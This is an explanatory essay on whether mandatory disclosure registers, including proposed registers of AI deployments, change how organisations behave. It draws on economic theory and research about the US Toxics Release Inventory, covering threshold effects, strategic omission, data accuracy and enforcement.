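# When mandatory disclosure registers change the behaviour of organisations that use AI

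## What a mandatory register is and how it might change behaviour

A disclosure register is an official list to which organisations must report specified facts about their activities, and which the public can read in whole or in part. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) traces compulsory disclosure in the United States to 1906, when Congress made food companies label their ingredients after journalists had described filthy meatpacking plants, and to the laws of 1933 and 1934 that made companies selling shares to the public reveal their officers, earnings and liabilities. Later registers cover toxic chemicals, greenhouse gases and lobbying. Since about 2020, cities and national governments have begun to ask organisations to list the AI systems they use or to report the harm those systems cause.

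An organisation that has to describe its conduct in public may take more care over it. Or it may fill in the form, carry on as before, and point to the form when somebody complains. The register then provides cover, meaning protection from criticism or regulation that an organisation gains by disclosing its conduct without changing it.

A deployment register lists AI systems in use and records who uses them, for what, on whom and with what safeguards. For example, a city might enter the model its welfare office uses to pick benefit claims for investigation. An incident register lists events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, such as a driverless taxi hitting a cyclist. Deployments are easier to check than incidents because a system in daily use has contracts, invoices and staff who work with it, while an incident may last only seconds and have few witnesses.

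The deployer is the organisation, such as a city, an employer or a taxi fleet, that uses an AI system in its own work. The provider is the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market. One organisation may be both, as when a company runs taxis on driving software it wrote. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues) notes that it is far from obvious which of them should answer for harm when a general-purpose model is built into someone else's product. The distinction also matters in practice for a register, because the provider knows how it built and tested the system, but usually only the deployer knows which people it affects and what the staff do with its output.

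Many registers require organisations to report only above a certain size, quantity or share of time, called the reporting threshold. Coverage is the share of reportable activities that appear in the register.

Governments choose disclosure over bans or licences partly because it requires less expertise and less agreement. A regulator with few AI specialists can still order organisations to publish whatever is relevant, as Guha and colleagues point out, whereas a ban or a licence needs somebody to write down exactly what is allowed. Lawmakers must broadly agree that the harms of facial recognition outweigh its benefits before they ban police from using it, but they can make police forces disclose that they use it if they agree only that the public has an interest in knowing. The disadvantage is that disclosure is less precise than a standard or a tax, which makes it clear to a firm what to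 change. Under a duty to disclose, the firm decides whether, when and how to change anything, and any pressure to do so has to come from other people's reactions.

### How an entry could lead to different conduct

Fung and colleagues describe that pressure as a cycle with six parts: a rule requires disclosure; the disclosure produces new information; users take in and weigh the information; they act on it; the discloser notices and weighs what they do; and the discloser responds. If any part fails, the cycle fails. Their example of a successful cycle is restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County, where since 1997 restaurants have had to display in the window a grade of A, B or C, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist. Researchers found that restaurants with high grades earned more and those with a C earned less, that hygiene improved, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related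 illness. The cycle works there because diners see the grade when they are choosing where to eat, they have other restaurants nearby, and owners can see the response in the week's takings.

Disclosure of medical errors by American hospitals worked badly. Telling an error from an unavoidable bad outcome can take a long expert investigation. Most patients paid no attention to hospital report cards, and many had little choice of hospital because of where they lived or what their insurance covered. Few people witness an error, so it was extremely difficult to make hospitals report accurately.

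Users can also react in ways that do not help. Fung and colleagues therefore distinguish between a policy that has effects and one that achieves its aim. Their example is a new nutrition label meant to reduce the risk of heart disease. Shoppers who read it and switch to a biscuit low in calories but high in saturated fat have changed their behaviour but done little to lower that risk. Three of the researchers later reviewed eighteen American and international policies in *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people meant to use it.

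It is hard to say who the users of an AI register would be. According to the 2004 account, labels on hazardous substances in workplaces had little impact, partly because workers have so little choice about where they work and so little power to change conditions there. Someone whose benefit claim an algorithm has flagged is in much the same position, since she cannot take the claim to another city. When the deployer is a public body, the users who act on the disclosure will more often be journalists, councillors, courts or campaign groups, and they can threaten the body's legitimacy rather than its revenue. That may well be enough to change its behaviour, but only if somebody with time and a platform reads the register.

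Organisations that have to disclose information sometimes change their behaviour before anyone has used it. Food companies brought out healthier product lines well before nutrition labels became compulsory, and manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures came out. Managers who care about reputation try to predict how people will react to the information.

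A register can also work without an outside audience, because an organisation that must report a quantity first has to find out what it is. Michael Kraft, Troy Abel and Mark Stephan start from this idea in a paper in the US Environmental Protection Agency workshop proceedings *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004). They assume, but do not test in that paper, that toxic release figures change how managers see the risk. In their model, the figures may be new to managers, contradict what they had believed, or push the subject up the company's agenda. There is some support for this from finance. According to Guha and colleagues, disclosure requirements led hedge funds to change their internal governance, which made their reports more accurate.

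The same duty can discourage measurement, though. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews economic models in which a seller who must publish everything it learns about its product prefers to learn less. One example is a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to release the findings. A deployer that must publish its error rates by ethnic group only if it has calculated them has a similar reason not to calculate them. If the law also required it to calculate them, it could not lawfully avoid disclosure this way.

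Regulators can also use registers to decide where to direct their attention. The EPA described federal, state and local governments using its toxic release data to set priorities, measure progress and target areas of special concern. An inspectorate with twenty staff and several thousand deployers to supervise could choose its inspections much better with a list of who uses which AI systems, and on whom, than by guessing. But the list would direct inspectors towards the organisations that reported, and those with the most to hide may not have done so.

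A register can be useful even if conduct stays the same. *Regulation with direct benefits of information disclosure and imperfect monitoring* (Evans, Gilpatric and Liu, 2009) distinguishes two benefits of making firms disclose harmful emissions. The firms may emit less, and the people at risk learn valuable information that had been private. Similarly, a job applicant who discovers that software scored her application can contest the score. It is harder to establish whether the register also changes how the employer chooses or runs its software.

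### Why silence should count against a firm, and often doesn't

One argument holds that compulsory registers should be unnecessary. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may state a minimum or say nothing, but may not lie. Suppose the seller labels a box "at least six". If it held more, the seller would have written the higher number, because buyers would then have paid more. So it must hold exactly six. By the same reasoning, a box with no label must be empty, since a seller with any apples in the box would have gained by saying so.

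In the general result, buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed. A seller who says only that the goods are grade three, six or seven gets the price of grade three, the lowest of them. So even a monopolist who will never meet these buyers again does best to tell the whole truth.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party chooses which facts a decision-maker sees. One of his examples is a regulated firm facing its regulator. If communication costs nothing and the regulator can detect that something is missing, she responds with "extreme skepticism", and the firm's best reply is to disclose everything. Across a whole market, this leads to what economists call unravelling, in which the best firm publishes first, then the next best publishes to avoid being mistaken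 for one of the rest, and so on until only the worst is silent.

In practice, voluntary disclosure is often incomplete. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the prediction that all sellers will disclose, including that disclosure is free, that quality varies along a single well-defined scale, that sellers know their own quality, and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. When disclosure is costly, only sellers above a certain quality disclose, so those who stay silent include average sellers as well as bad ones. Hospitals that do well in rankings tend to advertise their results, while average ones keep quiet.

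Readers are also less suspicious than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a simple game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and they guessed fairly accurately that many receivers would not be sceptical enough about what was withheld. Receivers kept making this mistake unless they got repeated feedback, which someone who looks up one AI system once does not get.

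According to *Certification Design with Common Values*, Dye showed in 1985 that if some sellers do not know their own quality, those with bad results can stay silent and pass for the uninformed. Many deployers plausibly do not know how accurate their systems are, so a deployer that knows its system performs badly can stay silent and pass for one of them. Readers also disagree about what counts as good news. If some residents want faster decisions and others want no machine involved in their cases, saying nothing can be an organisation's safest course, a problem discussed in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018).

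The biggest gap between the theory and a deployment register is probably that someone searching the register can't tell why a company is missing from it. Grossman's buyer can see that there is a box, but someone who finds no entry for a company doesn't know whether it has anything to disclose. The company may use no AI, may fall below the reporting threshold, may not know that a supplier built AI into its payroll software, or may have left the entry out on purpose. Milgrom's condition that the decision-maker can detect withholding therefore does not hold. A nil return, a signed statement that an organisation has nothing to report, partly restores this condition because it replaces a blank with a claim that an inspector can show to be false.

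### The decision to leave an entry out

Strategic omission means leaving out, splitting or reclassifying an activity so that it does not appear in the register. A simple calculation shows when it pays. Let *C* be the cost to an organisation of appearing in the register. Staff time for the form is part of this, but the larger part is likely to be the complaints, lawsuits, lost customers and inspections that follow. Let *F* be the penalty for omission and *p* the probability that somebody detects it. An organisation that looks only at the money omits the entry when

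*C* > *pF*

A deployer might face a listing cost (*C*) of 200,000 dollars, a fine (*F*) of 50,000 dollars for not listing, and a detection probability (*p*) of 2 per cent. The expected penalty is then 0.02 × 50,000 = 1,000 dollars, so the deployer expects to save 199,000 dollars by not listing its system. Hiring more inspectors would not change this, because even if every omission were detected, the deployer would pay 50,000 dollars to avoid a cost of 200,000. Listing is cheaper only if *p* exceeds *C*/*F*, which here is 4. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no detection rate is high enough when *C* is greater than *F*. At a detection rate of 2 per cent, the fine would have to exceed 10 million dollars to make listing cheaper.

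The more an organisation stands to lose by disclosing a system, the stronger its motive to leave that system out of the register. Public pressure is meant to improve conduct by penalising organisations that list bad systems, but it also encourages them to omit those systems, which are the ones that most need disclosing. With the figures above, an organisation lists only systems that cost it less than 1,000 dollars to disclose, so the register fills up with low-risk systems such as chatbots that answer questions about rubbish collection.

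The expected penalty also limits how much improvement a register can produce. Suppose the deployer could repair its system for an amount *A*, after which listing it would do no damage. Repairing and listing the system would cost *A*, listing it as it is would cost *C*, and omitting it would cost an expected *pF*. The deployer will repair the system only if *A* is the smallest of the three. If omission were impossible, it would spend up to 200,000 dollars on repairs to avoid the embarrassment. Since it can omit the system at an expected cost of 1,000 dollars, it will spend no more than that on repairs.

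Real organisations do not act only on this calculation. Many comply because the law requires it or their lawyers tell them to, and *F* should include every consequence of discovery, such as a scandal or the loss of a big customer, which may far exceed the fine. The formula is a better guide to the direction of a change in behaviour than to its size. It also leaves out displacement, in which an organisation moves the harmful activity to a place or unit that the register does not cover. This may break no rule and so carry no penalty. A gate strengthens the incentive to register by withholding something valuable, such as a contract, a payment or a meeting, from anyone not registered. The unregistered organisation loses that value, *G*, whether or not an inspector finds it, so the condition for omission becomes *C* > *pF* + *G*.

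Raising *p* costs money. Guha and colleagues observe that finding misstatements and omissions takes auditors or internal whistleblowers, which reduces the cost advantage that made disclosure attractive. Governments often neglect this enforcement work, and Franke and Simons (2023), in *Enforcement and disclosure*, note that people tend to regard disclosure rules without sufficient enforcement as inconsequential. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, model a firm that decides how hard to investigate its own product and whether to publish what it finds, and is fined if caught concealing results. In their model, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also leads the firm to investigate less. This is the same problem as in the drug company example, and it suggests that heavier fines for concealment need to be paired with a duty to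 measure.

### Why a register's own totals cannot settle the question

A year-to-year fall in the harm recorded in a register is not reliable evidence that the register is working. The first year of reporting is usually also the first year of data, so there is no baseline, and any organisation that cleaned up in anticipation did so before the series began. The register does not record unregistered activity, so the total changes by the same amount whether a deployer scraps a system or stops reporting it. Reported quantities may be estimates, and an organisation can lower an estimate by changing the method. Kraft, Abel and Stephan, writing about toxic releases in the EPA proceedings, remark that the reported reductions are easier to document than to explain, since new regulations, the economics of particular industries and the decisions of a few large plants all affect the national figures.

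Incident counts are also hard to interpret without exposure data, the amount of use (such as miles driven or decisions made) needed to turn a count into a rate. If a taxi fleet reports 10 crashes over 1 million miles in one year and 20 crashes over 4 million miles in the next, its crash rate has halved, from 10 per million miles to 5, even though the count has doubled. Better reporting also raises the count, so a rising total may even be a sign that the register has begun to work.

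Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a group subject to a rule with the change in a similar group that is not. If harmful errors fall from 100 to 70 a year among deployers that must register, and from 100 to 85 among similar deployers elsewhere, a researcher credits the register with 15 of the 30 avoided errors and attributes the other 15 to whatever affected both groups. The estimate depends on the assumption that errors would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the rule. It also requires counts of errors in both groups, before and after the rule took effect, from a source other than the register.

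## The US Toxics Release Inventory: did plants pollute less or only report less?

The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) is a public register of the toxic chemicals that industrial plants in the United States release into the air, water and land. Congress created it in 1986 in the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Bui and Mayer (2003), in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, trace the Act to disasters such as Love Canal in New York State and Bhopal in India. Residents there often did not know which toxic substances local plants were using, and nobody had prepared for a leak. The Act required communities to draw up emergency plans, so that firefighters, police and hospitals would know what was stored where. It also aimed to reduce toxic releases, which nobody had tracked systematically before, without formally regulating them.

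Reported releases fell by 43 per cent between 1988 and 1999, and policymakers judged the register a tremendous success. By 1994, 22 states had reported reductions of more than half since 1988, while only three states and the District of Columbia had reported an increase (Bui, 2005, *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*). A plant could have contributed to the fall by releasing less, but also by estimating its releases differently or by using slightly less of a chemical so that it no longer had to report it.

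### Who has to report, and where the numbers come from

At first only manufacturing plants had to report. The EPA later added other industries, most recently natural gas processing in 2021, according to its *TRI Laws and Regulatory Activities*. A plant in a covered industry must report if it employs the equivalent of at least ten full-time workers and handles more than a set quantity of a listed chemical during the year. ALL4's *TRI Reporting 2026* (2026), a guide from an environmental consultancy, gives the thresholds as 25,000 pounds for a chemical the plant manufactures or processes and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in another way, for example as a solvent to clean metal parts. For chemicals of special concern, including mercury, lead and dioxins, the thresholds range from 0.1 grams to 100 pounds. The plant files a separate form for each chemical.

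These thresholds apply to the quantity a plant handles, whatever happens to it afterwards. A plant that uses 9,000 pounds of an ordinary solvent and lets it all evaporate does not have to report, while one that uses 11,000 pounds and captures all of it does. The list covered about 300 chemicals in the early years and more than 600 by 1995. In 1999, about 23,000 facilities reported releases of more than 2.3 billion pounds. For 2023, the EPA counted 21,669 facilities.

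The Act does not require plants to monitor their releases. Plants use measurements if they have them, and may otherwise submit a reasonable estimate. For example, a plant might estimate how much solvent evaporated by multiplying the amount it used by a standard emission factor, or by subtracting the amount that left in products and waste drums from the amount it bought. These two methods can give quite different figures.

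For years the EPA published these figures largely as plants submitted them. Bui describes a database with no uniform reporting standards and, before the 1996 reporting year, no quality assurance. The later quality surveys covered only about 50 plants. In some reports, total releases were smaller than the sum of releases to air, water and land. Researchers widely distrust the data for 1987, the first year, so they often start their trends in 1988. Plants now file through EPA software with automated checks, and staff follow up on suspected errors. This should catch most data-entry mistakes, but it can't establish whether a plausible estimate is right.

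### Real reductions at refineries

Some of the best evidence that plants actually polluted less comes from oil refineries. Bui linked refineries' TRI reports to confidential census data on what each plant bought and produced. Refineries suit this kind of study because crude oil makes up more than 90 per cent of their inputs, so they can't easily swap a listed chemical for an unlisted one.

Lower production does not explain the fall in releases, because refinery output rose from 14.6 million barrels a day in 1987 to 16.0 million in 1995. Refineries also shifted towards petrol and jet fuel, which tend to be associated with higher toxic releases. Between 1987 and 1992 the average refinery used more of three groups of toxic materials (benzol, toluene and xylene, and sulphuric acid), yet refineries reported releasing between 1.7 and 22 per cent less of them. Bui concludes that the improvement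 was real.

This is a strong argument against the idea that refineries merely produced less or changed their ingredients, but a weaker one against the idea that they changed their estimates, because the refineries themselves supplied the release figures. Reported toxic releases to air fell by about 40 per cent between 1988 and 1995, while those to water rose by about 54 per cent. Bui suspects that some pollution may have moved from air to water, where the rules on ordinary pollutants were looser. This could explain only a small part of the fall in air releases, which was some 42 million pounds, because water releases rose by less than 3 million.

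### A 6 per cent cut that looks like 100 per cent

Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a cleaning solvent a year, and a tenth of it evaporates, so the plant reports a release of 1,050 pounds. The next year it cuts its use by 6 per cent, to 9,870 pounds, and a tenth still evaporates, so it releases 987 pounds. Because its use is now below the 10,000-pound reporting threshold, it files nothing. The actual release has fallen by 63 pounds, but the register's total has fallen by 1,050, nearly seventeen times as much. To anyone comparing plants in the register, this one appears to have stopped releasing the solvent.

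The plant has broken no rule, so the penalty in the omission formula does not apply to it. It may not have been trying to avoid reporting, since a slow year would have had the same effect. A deployment register that exempted AI systems used for fewer than 10,000 decisions a year would have the same gap. An agency just above that threshold could leave the register by handing a few hundred cases back to its staff.

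Researchers can see some of what disappears from the inventory in Massachusetts, where a 1989 state law, the Toxics Use Reduction Act, makes plants report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release. When a plant stops reporting a chemical, the state's form invites it to say why, and about a third of plants answer. In *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report on a Harvard research grant, Stavins and Miller write that the closer a plant's use had been to the reporting threshold, the more likely the plant was to have fallen below it while still using the chemical. Their team used this relationship, drawn from the plants that answered, to predict why the others had stopped reporting.

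The next step was to estimate how much those plants went on releasing. Stavins and Miller give the example of a plant that reports 500 pounds of each of two chemicals in 1992, then 495 pounds of one and nothing for the other in 1993. The usual practice is to treat the missing release as zero, which makes the plant's total fall from 1,000 pounds to 495, a cut of 50.5 per cent. If the second chemical declined by 5 per cent, the average rate, the total is 970 pounds, a cut of 3 per cent. If it did not decline at all, the total is 995 pounds, a cut of 0.5 per cent.

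Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, published the results. Up to 40 per cent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts may come from plants that stopped reporting because of the thresholds. When researchers sort plants into four equal groups from cleanest to dirtiest, they may put a plant in the wrong group up to 45 per cent of the time. (Sorting at random would be wrong 75 per cent of the time.)

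The 40 per cent figure is an upper limit, because the highest estimates of missing releases assume that a plant which drops below the threshold keeps releasing the chemical at its last reported level indefinitely, and some plants surely cut further. Percentage reductions in Massachusetts were close to the national average, so the same limit may also apply to the whole country. If it does, at most 17 of the 43 percentage points would be an artefact of reporting, and the true fall would be at least about 26 per cent. This bound is rough and leaves out errors in the estimates themselves, but it implies that more than half of the reported fall was real.

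The ranking error may matter more in practice. A campaigner, investor or inspector who picks targets from a list with this many plants misranked will spend a lot of effort on the wrong ones. EPA's *2024 TRI Preliminary Dataset Basic Data Files* warns that a plant may be missing because it handles a chemical below the threshold, but it cannot identify those plants.

Reporting thresholds are also a political choice. While the Harvard team was finishing its work, the EPA proposed raising the threshold for some plants to save them time, and Stavins and Miller warned that the loss of information could be substantial. The agency cut back reporting anyway. Twelve states sued in 2007, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *States Sue EPA Over Data on Plants' Toxic Threat to Communities* (2007). Congress restored the earlier requirements in 2009.

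### Checking the figures against air monitors and first digits

If plants emitted less, nearby air monitors should have measured lower concentrations. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. Measured concentrations did not always fall much when reported emissions fell sharply. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to report, so a mismatch does not prove that any particular plant misreported. But it suggests that some of the reported decline did not happen.

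De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many large collections of figures, low first digits are much more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the probability that a number begins with the digit *d*:

*P*(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

In quantities that range from very small to very large, about 30.1 per cent of numbers should begin with 1, 17.6 per cent with 2 and only 4.6 per cent with 9. A release has to double to get from 1,000 to 2,000 pounds but grow by only a ninth to get from 9,000 to 10,000, so a release that grows at a steady rate spends far longer starting with 1 than with 9. People who invent numbers seldom reproduce this pattern, because they use the digits too evenly or favour round figures such as 5,000.

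Where higher first digits were steadily less common in the monitored concentrations, de Marchi and Hamilton expected the same pattern in the plants' reports. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not follow it. The researchers took this as a sign that plants were not giving accurate estimates.

*Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024), published in *Frontiers in Public Health*, was much more favourable, and concluded that its results validate the self-reported data and indicate a lack of widespread error or manipulation. It tested the total releases of 7,684 sites in areas with a history of declared floods. On average, the share of totals that began with each digit differed from the share predicted by Benford's Law by only about a third of a percentage point.

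That conclusion is too strong, and the 2024 result does not contradict the earlier one. The 2024 test used each site's total releases, so bad figures for two chemicals out of several hundred would hardly show. Mixing numbers from many different distributions also tends to produce Benford's pattern, even when the separate sets do not follow it.

A more basic limit is that a digit test cannot detect underreporting by a constant proportion, however large. If every plant reported half of what it released, the reports beginning with 1 would be those whose true figure began with 2 or 3. Under Benford's law these make up 17.6 + 12.5 = 30.1 per cent of the total, which is the share that should begin with 1. The other digits work out in the same way. Nor can the test detect plants that drop out of the register, unless the missing figures happen to share the same first digits. It can detect guessing,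 heavy rounding and invented numbers, provided the analyst tests one chemical at a time. A failure is only a reason to look more closely, because an honest engineer who rounds every estimate to the nearest 5,000 pounds will fail too.

There is some evidence that reporting can improve. In 2001 the EPA lowered the reporting threshold for lead to 100 pounds. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) used Benford's law to compare lead reports before and after the change, and found the later reports significantly more accurate. This surprised them, because both the chance of an audit and the expected penalty for misreporting had apparently fallen. Their explanation is that the rule made plants invest in the organisation needed to report lead properly, and that the public was becoming more aware of the danger. However, a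 lower threshold also brings in many smaller plants, which by itself could shift the digits towards Benford's pattern, so some of the improvement may come from a change in which plants were reporting.

### Investors and homeowners

Researchers have studied investors more than any other outsiders who might put pressure on polluters, usually with event studies. The researcher works out how a company's shares normally move with the market and uses this to predict their return on the day the news comes out. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted return. If shares were predicted to rise by 0.4 per cent but fell by 0.3 per cent, the abnormal return is −0.7 per cent.

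Hamilton (1995) and Konar and Cohen (1997) applied this method to the publicly traded companies in the register. According to Bui, both papers found significant negative abnormal returns on the day the EPA announced the figures. Khanna and colleagues (1998) found that chemical companies suffered stock market losses with repeated announcements, once investors could compare a company with its own past. Companies that suffered these losses later reduced their on-site releases but sent more waste off site.

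Bui found that the two earlier papers wrongly treat each company as a separate piece of evidence. The EPA publishes every company's figures on the same day, so other news that day can move many share prices together. In 1990 it published them on the day OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, announced a price increase. Gains in fifty oil companies' shares that day are therefore closer to one observation than to fifty.

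Bui then repeated the exercise for oil companies. On the first announcement day, 19 June 1989, those in the register had an average abnormal return of about −0.7 per cent, similar to the earlier result. But when she grouped the companies into a single portfolio and followed it around each yearly announcement, the return differed from zero at the 5 per cent level on only 4 of 50 days, two up and two down. Chance alone would produce two or three such days. Companies whose releases had gone up did no worse than the rest. Her results cover only oil companies, and she did not rerun the earlier papers' analyses on their full samples, so she weakened the case for investor pressure but did not refute it.

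People who live near a plant have more at stake than its shareholders, and their reaction should show up in house prices. Bui and Mayer tracked prices in Massachusetts from 1987 to 1992, using indexes built from repeated sales of the same houses so that differences between towns would not distort the comparison. Neither the first publication of TRI data nor later reductions in toxic releases had a significant effect on prices. The estimates were precise enough to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a price rise of more than 0.5 per cent from even an unusually large reduction.

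Bui and Mayer checked whether the figures had left house prices unchanged because residents already knew which plants were dirty. Their evidence points against this. The result held in places where many people read newspapers and for the part of the releases that residents could not have predicted, and prices did not move ahead of the announcements. Bui and Mayer also found that releases fell no faster in communities better placed to organise against a polluter. The effect on house prices is still open to question, since *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure* (Doshi, Dowell and Toffel, 2011) cites a 2006 paper by Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari in which disclosure did lower the value of neighbouring houses. Even lower prices might not worry a plant because, as Bui and Mayer point out, a manufacturer that wants to expand may be glad of cheaper land next door.

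### Regulators as readers

State governments seem to have made more use of the figures than homeowners did. By 2004 some 35 states had added their own right-to-know rules, and Bui compared refineries under these different policies. Some states added only extra reporting, technical help, public education or grants. Refineries there were no cleaner, relative to their capacity, than those in states that relied on the federal register alone. In states that set a numerical target for reducing toxic releases, refineries released 7.7 pounds a year less per barrel of daily capacity, after adjusting for their starting levels, against a sample average of 8.8 pounds. Comparing refineries before and after a state adopted its target gave a larger difference, of about 14 pounds.

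Those numbers are suspiciously large, and the states with targets already had much dirtier refineries, which left more room to improve. Bui's statistical checks gave no sign that cleaner states had simply been the ones to choose targets. If she is right, the register worked by giving state officials the information and the motive to regulate. Patten provides some support for this in a 1998 paper, which found that releasing TRI data led badly polluted states to spend more on environmental programmes.

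Much of the reduction probably had little to do with toxic disclosure. American law also limits ordinary air pollutants such as sulphur dioxide and soot, and counties that fail the national air standards face much stricter rules. Refineries in those counties released 2.6 pounds less toxic material per barrel of daily capacity than refineries elsewhere, against an average of 8.7 pounds. Refineries that spent more on running equipment to control ordinary air pollution also released fewer toxics into the air. Equipment that a plant installs to satisfy one rule can evidently reduce pollutants that the rule doesn't cover, and the register's figures don't separate those reductions from any caused by disclosure.

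Requiring plants to plan also seems to have helped. During the 1990s fourteen states made plants write plans for reducing toxic chemicals and file public progress reports. Using data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants, the Harvard team found that those under such laws cut their releases by 30 per cent more than the others. The laws didn't require cuts of any particular size, but a manager who has to write a plan will probably find some that are cheap to make. The release figures come from the TRI, so the caveat about thresholds applies here too, because a plant that reduces its use of a chemical is more likely to fall below the threshold and stop reporting.

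### Raw numbers and processed ones

The simplest summary of the TRI is total pounds released, which counts a pound of arsenic the same as a pound of acetone, although arsenic is much more dangerous. Suppose a plant releases 10,000 pounds less acetone and 20 pounds more arsenic. Its total falls by 9,980 pounds. If a pound of arsenic does as much harm as 1,000 pounds of acetone (an invented ratio), the harm rises by the equivalent of 10,000 pounds of acetone. A manager whose job is to reduce the total might well make this trade.

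In *Information Disclosure Policy*, Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp compared what states did with the inventory data. Some states published the raw figures for their own plants, while others turned the figures into reports and analysis. Publishing raw data was associated with fewer pounds of chemicals released but had little effect on health risks, whereas processing the data led to significant reductions in risk. Bae and colleagues conclude that simply distributing the data was ineffective and in some instances counterproductive.

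This result may differ from Bui's because she studied a single industry and counted pounds, a measure that Bae and colleagues found to be misleading. She found that extra disclosure and assistance made no difference unless a state also set a target. States willing to pay for analysis may also have had more active regulators, in which case the reports account for only part of the effect. Either way, the result bears directly on deployment registers. A council that lists forty AI systems in a spreadsheet has given its residents raw data, and somebody still has to work out which three could cause a person to lose her home.

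### Which plants responded

Doshi and colleagues asked what kind of plant improves when it has to disclose more. They took advantage of an expansion of the chemical list, which gave thousands of plants a new duty at the same moment. Plants close to their company's headquarters improved faster than distant ones, and those belonging to privately held firms improved faster than those of publicly traded ones. Both groups also made larger cuts in particularly harmful emissions. (On plant size the draft contradicts itself: its abstract has smaller plants improving more and its introduction larger ones.)

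Their explanation for the first result is that senior managers live in the same community as the plant and hear about it from neighbours, and that headquarters can more easily send expertise to a nearby plant than to a distant one. The second result counts against the theory that the stock market drives the clean-up, because if falling share prices were the main source of pressure, companies with traded shares should have responded more strongly than companies without them.

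### Access to the regulator's files

The TRI records the releases that plants report, but not what inspectors found, which complaints they ignored or why they approved a permit. People can request such records under state freedom-of-information laws, which vary greatly in strength. Cordis, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom of Information and Corporate Pollution*, scored each state's law from 1 to 9 on features such as exemptions, fees, time limits and penalties for officials who refuse to comply. They then used TRI data from 1991 to 2020 to see what publicly traded companies did when a state's score changed.

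Cordis and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare companies' emissions in states that changed their law and states that did not, with no other change to the law in the three years before or after. Each additional point on the scale reduced a firm's toxic emissions by about 5 per cent. Emissions in the two groups had moved together before the change, and earlier pollution levels did not predict which states would strengthen their laws. They also paired nearby plants on opposite sides of a state border, where economic conditions are similar, and found that those under the stronger law emitted less.

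Environmental agencies in states with stronger laws received more requests, and states with more requests had less pollution. The effect was concentrated in states with more corruption and more lenient environmental policies, as one would expect if requests work by exposing officials who go easy on polluters. In one example from the paper, a couple in Woburn, Massachusetts, used the state law to uncover an unannounced plan to expand a landfill, with no assessment of the effects on health or the environment. The city dropped the plan after a public outcry.

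These are still the companies' own release figures, so some of the 5 per cent could be a change in reporting, although easier access to government files seems unlikely to make a company bolder about understating its emissions. Every plant in the study was already in the TRI, so the additional reduction came from letting people see what the regulator was doing about the pollution.

### More disclosure and less enforcement in 2025 and 2026

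The register has continued to grow under the second Trump administration. Most of the additions are PFAS, synthetic chemicals that persist in the environment and the human body. A 2019 law adds new ones automatically each year. Nine joined for the 2025 reporting year, and in February 2026 the EPA (2026) added a salt of the compound PFHxS, which brought the number of listed PFAS to 206. The reporting threshold for the salt is 100 pounds, and the first reports are due in July 2027. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes PFAS Rulemakings* (2026), a larger 2024 proposal to add 16 more individual PFAS and 15 categories was still pending in July 2026, and the government's regulatory agenda scheduled a final rule for that month.

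Funding has been less steady. EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026) lists spending on the TRI and related right-to-know work at $12.2 million in 2025 and $7.0 million in 2026, and requests $13.1 million for 2027. It also proposes cutting compliance monitoring from $106.5 million to $68.5 million and civil enforcement from $231.1 million to $137.0 million. In May 2026, three months after adding the PFHxS salt to the register, the agency proposed rescinding its decision to regulate PFHxS in drinking water.

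A government can thus expand disclosure while cutting back regulation, and cite the disclosure when critics object to the cuts. The EPA published its analysis of the 2023 data under the headline *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025). If Bui is right that ordinary regulation produced much of the decline, the decline may not continue under a larger register with fewer inspectors, and the plants themselves will report the figures that would show this.

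### How much credit the register deserves

Congress applied the TRI to the whole country at once, so researchers had no comparison group of similar American plants outside the register. Most of the stronger studies measure the effect of something added to the register, such as a state target, a planning requirement, an official analysis or a stronger right to see government files. They show that these additions made a difference among plants that were already disclosing, but not what would have happened without the register.

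Chlorine manufacturing is a partial exception, because researchers can observe a plant's technology without relying on the TRI. Stavins and Miller describe a study that followed chlorine plants from 1976 to 2001, while the industry was moving to a cleaner process. Plants that had to report to the TRI were no more likely than others to adopt the cleaner process, and those using an older, dirtier process were no more likely to close. Most of the change came from new plants opening and old ones shutting. Regulation of chlorine's customers, such as paper mills, did speed up the closures by reducing demand. Chlorine is a small industry with very expensive equipment, so disclosure may have had more influence in industries where changes were cheaper.

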